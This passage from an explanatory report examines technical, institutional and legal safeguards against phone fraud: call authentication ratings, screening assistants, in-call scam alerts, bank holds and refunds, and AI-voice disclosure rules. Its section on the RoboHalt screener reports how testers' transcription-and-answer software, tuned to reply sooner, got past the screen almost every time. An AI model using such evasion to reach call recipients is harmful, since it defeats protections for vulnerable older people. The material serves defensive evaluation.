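An operator could instead allow actions that are easy to reverse, such as booking an appointment, and restrict payments to a short list of recipients that the caller has approved by letter or in person. If payments were limited to $50 a month, a fraudster who got onto that list could take only $50 before the next monthly statement. Because the assistant would never need to ask for a card number during a call, regular callers could learn to hang up on anyone who did.

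## Tests of technical, institutional and legal safeguards

Warnings, callbacks and family passwords depend on people remembering what to do while a caller is pressuring them. Phone companies, banks and governments can reduce this burden by blocking calls, holding payments or banning certain types of call. Published tests of these safeguards mostly measure how well the technology works, and rarely measure whether people lose less money.

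### How phone companies sign and check a call

Phone companies use call authentication to expose caller-ID spoofing. In the United States, they must apply the STIR/SHAKEN standards on the internet-based parts of their networks, with some exemptions. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, explains the process.

Suppose a clinic phones a patient. The clinic's phone company attaches a digitally signed record to the call. The record contains the company's name, the clinic's number and a rating of A, B or C, and it travels with the call through any companies in between. The patient's phone company then checks the signature using a public key, a code that the signing company makes available. It can use the result to decide whether to block or label the call, and it may show a check mark or the word "verified" on the patient's phone.

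The company that signs a call gives it an A rating if it knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. It gives a B if it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right, and a C if it has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad. Genuine calls can get a B or a C, so neither rating proves that the number is false.

Even a correct A rating verifies only the number. A fraudster who opens an account in a business name and calls from his own number isn't spoofing, so his phone company can properly give him an A. The FCC (2025) acknowledged that, for people receiving calls, authentication "often does not let them know who is calling". It proposed that phone companies send the caller's verified name whenever they signal to a customer's phone that a call has the top rating. That would make it harder to pose as a bank, but people still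 couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar company was honest.

### Where signatures go missing

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature that month, the highest share the firm had recorded. Its data come from hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus' software. Only 33.8% of calls had an A rating, up from 30.1% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*.

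TNS (2026), which sells call-protection services, reports that the seven largest American phone companies sign about 85% of the calls they exchange with other companies, compared with around 20% for smaller companies.

Only internet-based equipment can carry a call's signature, so a single stretch of older network along the route removes it, even if the companies at both ends have modern systems. *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* describes this as a leading cause of unsigned calls. It also reports an FCC proposal that would give companies with older networks two years to upgrade or adopt another method. TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately send calls through older equipment to hide their part in them.

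A call from a bank may reach a woman's traditional landline without its signature, even though the bank's phone company signed it. Her handset probably can't display a check mark either. If the signature does reach her own phone company, the company can use it to block suspicious calls before her phone rings.

The operator of a phone-line assistant could check the rating on an inbound call before letting the assistant refer to that caller's earlier conversations. But refusing to recognize anyone whose call arrived unsigned would exclude many people with older lines. A keypad PIN would still work on those lines.

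### Top ratings on fraudulent calls

In the best-known failure, Lingo Telecom gave an A rating to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. The FCC found that Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer had the right to use the numbers.

Other mistaken ratings are common. The American Bankers Association analyzed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or B rating. TNS found that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls in the first half of 2026 had an A rating. Criminals can also break into a legitimate customer's system. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* describes about 45 investigations that traced spoofed, A-rated calls to a hacked calling platform.

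The ratings are still somewhat informative. In TransNexus's August data, A-rated calls were about half as likely to be robocalls as calls overall (1.6% compared with 3.2%), while the shares for B-rated and C-rated calls were 3.8% and 7.8%. But some robocalls are legal, and these figures don't count scam calls made by live callers.

A phone company can combine a weak clue like this with others, such as how many calls a number makes in an hour, but the person answering sees only a label and may read too much into it. In *I used to live in Florida* (Munyaka, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), 27 people installed an app that imitated incoming calls for two weeks. They answered 40% of the calls labeled "Verified Caller ID" and 24% of those with no label. One man answered a verified call from a Florida number because he had once lived there, although he realized it might be spam. If a fraudster's call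 gets the top rating by mistake, the label could make people more likely to answer it.

American rules also put pressure on the companies that let fraudulent calls onto the network. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), every phone company must file a plan for dealing with illegal robocalls, and others may accept calls directly only from companies with a filing in the database, which contains more than 11,000 filings. Companies must already take steps to know their customers and avoid carrying large amounts of illegal traffic. The FCC's 2026 proposals would specify the required checks and make it easier to keep offenders out.

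### Screening calls before the phone rings

A screening assistant answers unknown callers and decides whether to put them through. Pandit, Sarker and colleagues built one called RoboHalt, described in *Combating Robocalls with Phone Virtual Assistant Mediated Interaction* (2023). It puts approved numbers through immediately and blocks blacklisted ones. Because a recording can't respond sensibly, RoboHalt asks everyone else two to five ordinary questions in varying order, such as "How are you doing?" or "Who are you trying to reach?", and may ask them to hold or repeat something.

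Students and security testers then tried to get automated calls past it.

| Automated caller | Share of calls blocked |
| --- | --- |
| Recordings of real robocalls | 95% |
| The same recordings, starting with a request for the person by name | 87% |
| Prepared answers, played in different orders | 84% |
| Software that transcribed each question and picked a suitable answer | 33% |
| The same software, adjusted to answer sooner | 4% |

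The software in the last two rows used commercial speech services and matched keywords. It was far simpler than the AI agents now on sale, but it defeated the assistant almost every time, though the tester had studied RoboHalt's questions. Pandit and colleagues had excluded AI callers that sound convincingly human from the threats RoboHalt was designed to stop, arguing that they would cost criminals too much. Figueiredo and colleagues' estimate of about 39 cents per AI voice-phishing call weakens that argument. At that price, one loss of $2,210, the median for older Americans defrauded by phone in 2024, would pay for more than 5,600 calls.

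RoboHalt can't stop human fraudsters, and a criminal who spoofs a number on the approved list gets through. Adding call authentication would help if the assistant trusted a listed number only when the call arrived with an A rating.

Screening can also get in the way of genuine callers. Forty people tried RoboHalt by playing the caller through a web page. They generally found the questions easy to answer, and only 5% objected to the number of questions. But all of them spoke fluent English, and only about a quarter were over 50. Some asked RoboHalt how it was, and it did not respond. The problem would be worse for a genuine AI service that phones older people, since a screener built to reject machines might block every call unless the person or a relative had already put the service on the approved list.

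Pandit and colleagues also tested the screening feature on Google's Pixel phones in 2022. They made calls that displayed the numbers of 200 ordinary businesses and played obvious robocall messages. Google's assistant blocked none of them and passed each one on with a transcript. When the calls displayed 200 numbers that had drawn many complaints, the assistant blocked about 52%, put 32% through with a warning and the rest through without one. The researchers concluded that Google was judging calls by the displayed number rather than the words of the message. Google may have changed the feature since.

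A phone company could run a screener on its own equipment, so the screener would work with a landline or keypad phone. Pandit and colleagues described this option but didn't test it.

### Alerts while a fraudster is talking

If a call gets through, software can listen to the conversation and warn the person. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 571 South Korean phone scams in which criminals posed as prosecutors. The models learned to recognize a scam, explain the caller's purpose and predict what the caller would say next. The idea is that someone who sees the fraudster's next line before hearing it will become certain that the call is a scam.

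The researchers divided 98 people into three groups and played them a simulated call from a prosecutor, with 40 scripted lines in sound and text. One group got no alerts, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and the third got SCRIPTMIND's predictions at every stage. The table shows each group's average suspicion score, with higher scores meaning more suspicion.

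| What the caller was doing | No alerts | One alert | Alerts at every stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introducing a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Explaining the person's supposed involvement | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Setting up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Asking for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Announcing a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The differences between the groups were statistically significant only in the last two stages (p = 0.039 and p = 0.024). Kim and colleagues conclude that repeated predictions protect people better than a single warning, which they say had no significant effect compared with no alerts.

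The table only weakly supports that conclusion. By the end of the call, people who had seen one alert were 1.2 points more suspicious than those who had seen none, and only 0.1 points less suspicious than those who had seen alerts throughout. With about 33 people per group, the true difference between one alert and continuous alerts could be nearly a point in either direction. A single alert when the caller asks for financial details may work almost as well as alerts throughout the call, and would be much less tiring.

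Participants also knew that the call might be fraudulent, which made all three groups suspicious from the start. They had no money at risk, and the experiment measured how they felt rather than whether they would hang up. Kim and colleagues point out that a real fraudster can explain a warning away, for instance with forged court documents.

### When most alerts are wrong

Even accurate detection software can give mostly false alarms, for the same reason that people listening for cloned voices would: most calls are genuine. Suppose 1 call in 200 is a scam, and a detector catches 95% of scams but also flags 2% of genuine calls. Out of 20,000 calls, 100 are scams and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 398 of the 19,900 genuine calls:

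share of alerts that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 398) ≈ 0.19

Someone who gets five calls a day would see about 45 alerts a year, and roughly 36 of them would be wrong.

The 2% false-alarm rate is realistic for a good system. Half of the conversations in Kim and colleagues' test were genuine, and their best model's error figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2% of those. GPT-4o, without special training, flagged about 20%. At a 20% false-alarm rate, even a detector that caught every scam would be right in only about one alert in forty. All the genuine conversations involved a police officer issuing a summons, so the test doesn't show how often the software would flag a call from a pharmacy or a daughter asking to borrow money.

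The simplest improvement is to check fewer calls, for example by ignoring numbers in the person's address book. If 1 in 20 of the remaining calls was a scam, about 71% of the detector's alerts would be correct with the same error rates. However, it would miss a fraudster who spoofed a relative's number.

Munyaka and colleagues looked for warning fatigue, in which people start to ignore warnings that are often wrong, and didn't find it. Participants in their two-week study answered 13% of calls marked "Potential Spam", a label that was wrong half the time, and 9% of those marked "Spam", which was always right. The difference could be due to chance.

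This is only mildly reassuring. Each person was scheduled to receive only six calls with each label, and the results do not rule out a gap of more than ten percentage points. Missing a mock call also had no consequences, whereas someone who misses a hospital appointment because of a false alarm may switch the alerts off.

A familiar name weakened warnings more clearly than false alarms did. In a separate online survey of 143 people, 9% said they would answer a call marked "Spam", and 25% said they would if the warning also showed a caller's name. Some people in the two-week study answered calls marked as spam because they recognized the number and assumed the software had made a mistake. A fraudster can exploit this by spoofing a relative's number.

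### Results from phone companies

South Korean phone companies have put call-monitoring software into ordinary use, but the figures they publish don't show whether it prevents fraud. Edaily (2026) reported that in November 2026 KT launched a new version of its voice phishing detector, which analyzes the caller's voice and manner of speaking as well as the words. SK Telecom's call app warns people about suspected voice phishing during calls. Choi (2026) reported in iNews24 that the app's users sent a government agency about 1,300 reports of unwanted calls in the first month after the app added a reporting function.

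The agency uses the reports to identify numbers for phone companies to block, so a report from one smartphone owner could protect someone with a keypad phone. But 1,300 is a count of reports, and many may be about salespeople. To show an effect, the companies would need to compare losses among similar customers with and without the software. *Why Can't Telco Stop '010' Voice Phishing Calls?* (Kim, 2026) reports criticism that phone companies are failing to block voice phishing effectively.

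Verizon promotes the RAZ Memory Cell Phone, a simplified phone that shows photographs of up to six trusted contacts. A caregiver can use an app to block every unknown number, according to *Verizon targets rising phone scams against older adults* (Mitchell, 2026). This should stop most strangers without having to detect scams, but it would also block calls from a new doctor or from a hospital using a different number. It gives the caregiver a lot of control too, which may suit someone with dementia better than someone who has never wanted a smartphone.

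| Safeguard | Works on a landline or basic phone? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A "verified" label | Rarely, because older networks remove signatures and many handsets can't show the label | People answer more calls, including fraudulent ones that get a good rating |
| Blocking by the phone company | Yes | Many spoofed calls still get good ratings |
| A screening assistant | Yes, if the phone company runs it | Stops recordings but not AI or human callers |
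| Alerts from an app | No | Raised suspicion in one simulated call |
| A list of approved callers | Only with a suitable phone or service | Verizon gives no test results |
| Checks by a bank | Yes, because they don't depend on the phone | Few direct measurements of prevented fraud |

### Delays, trusted contacts and refunds

A bank can still stop a fraud after the caller has convinced someone to pay. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days while they investigate. American brokerage firms must try to get the name of a trusted contact from each customer. The firm can phone this person if it suspects fraud, but the contact can't withdraw money. Firms may also temporarily hold suspicious withdrawals from the accounts of people aged 65 and over.

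These measures give people the time that fraudsters try to deny them. But banks, like call detectors, raise false alarms, and wrongly holding a payment may delay someone's rent. A fraudster who stays on the line can also tell the victim how to answer the bank's questions. A trusted contact doesn't help someone who has no close family, or someone whose relative is taking the money.

Since October 2024, Britain has also required banks to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so both have a reason to stop the payment. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. In the United States, federal law generally protects customers when a criminal makes the transfer, but not when the criminal persuades them to make it.

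The British rule works for anyone with a bank account, whatever phone they have, but it doesn't cover cash, including cash paid into Bitcoin machines. Its cap would also matter a great deal in the United States, where very large losses make up most of the money older people report losing. Under the cap, someone who lost $500,000 would get back less than a quarter of it.

Refund totals show who bore the loss, not whether a safeguard prevented fraud. If fraud falls after a new rule, the rule may not be the cause, because criminals' methods and technology change at the same time. A bank could learn more by randomly choosing which moderately suspicious payments to hold for a day, then comparing how many customers in each group later reported fraud.

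### Rules on AI voices

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Anyone who uses one for an outbound call therefore generally needs the recipient's prior consent, except in an emergency, and must state who is responsible for the call. An American service that used an AI to check on older people by phone would need to think about consent before the first call. The ruling doesn't affect calls that people make to 1-800-ChatGPT, because those are inbound.

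The ruling lets regulators act against unwanted AI calls without first proving fraud. In August 2024 the FCC also proposed requiring callers to announce that they are using an AI-generated voice. The Supreme Court has since decided that trial courts hearing lawsuits under the 1991 law don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of it, so a court could read "artificial" more narrowly.

European law focuses on disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires companies to design AI systems that talk with people so that those people learn by the start of the conversation that they are dealing with an AI. This covers both inbound and outbound calls. The rule exempts cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but an operator would be unwise to rely on that exemption with inexperienced callers, because listeners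 in experiments often mistook AI voices for human ones. A phone survey like Maurya's in India, in which nobody told the women that the voice was AI, would generally need an announcement in Europe.

The US Senate's aging committee held a hearing on AI and fraud against older people on July 29, 2026. IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026) reports the testimony of Deborah Del Mastro, who believed for five and a half hours that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. "It was absolutely her voice," she told the senators. She sent $5,400 before learning that her daughter was safe. If her bank had recognized the payment as suspicious, even a one-day hold would have lasted longer than the call.

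Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association said that banks increasingly use AI to detect suspicious transactions before the money leaves an account. He argued that technology and phone companies should share responsibility because it is best to stop criminals before they reach victims. Banks have an interest in spreading the cost, but his point about stopping criminals early is sound.

Senators used the hearing to promote bills that would create a national anti-scam strategy and a central place to report fraud, improve police training, and study how AI affects older people. As IANS describes them, these proposals wouldn't change what happens during a call. A central reporting service could still help people who are offline, if they can use it by phone. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had written to companies including OpenAI and Meta to ask how they protect older adults and people with disabilities.

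### Whether announcing an AI changes what people do

Criminals will ignore a duty to announce that a voice is AI, so the duty can't directly help people recognize a fraudulent call. It may even mislead them, because someone used to honest services saying "I'm an AI assistant" might assume that a voice that doesn't say so is human.

Disclosure could still help people use genuine services more carefully, but knowing that a voice is AI doesn't seem to be enough. In the experiments by Figueiredo and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, many people who recognized an AI still gave it confidential information or accepted its answers. But these people worked this out for themselves, and an announcement at the start of a call might affect them differently.

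An announcement might also put people off answering sensitive questions like those in Maurya's survey. That would be a real drawback, but it wouldn't justify deceiving them. An operator could try to reduce their reluctance by explaining what happens to the answers and offering a human interviewer.

The wording of the greeting probably also matters. A caller who has never used an AI assistant learns little from hearing "I'm an AI assistant." The greeting could add something she can act on, such as "I sometimes get dates and amounts wrong, and I will never ask for your card number." An operator could test this by giving callers one of the two greetings at random and comparing how many in each group ask where an answer came from or request a human.
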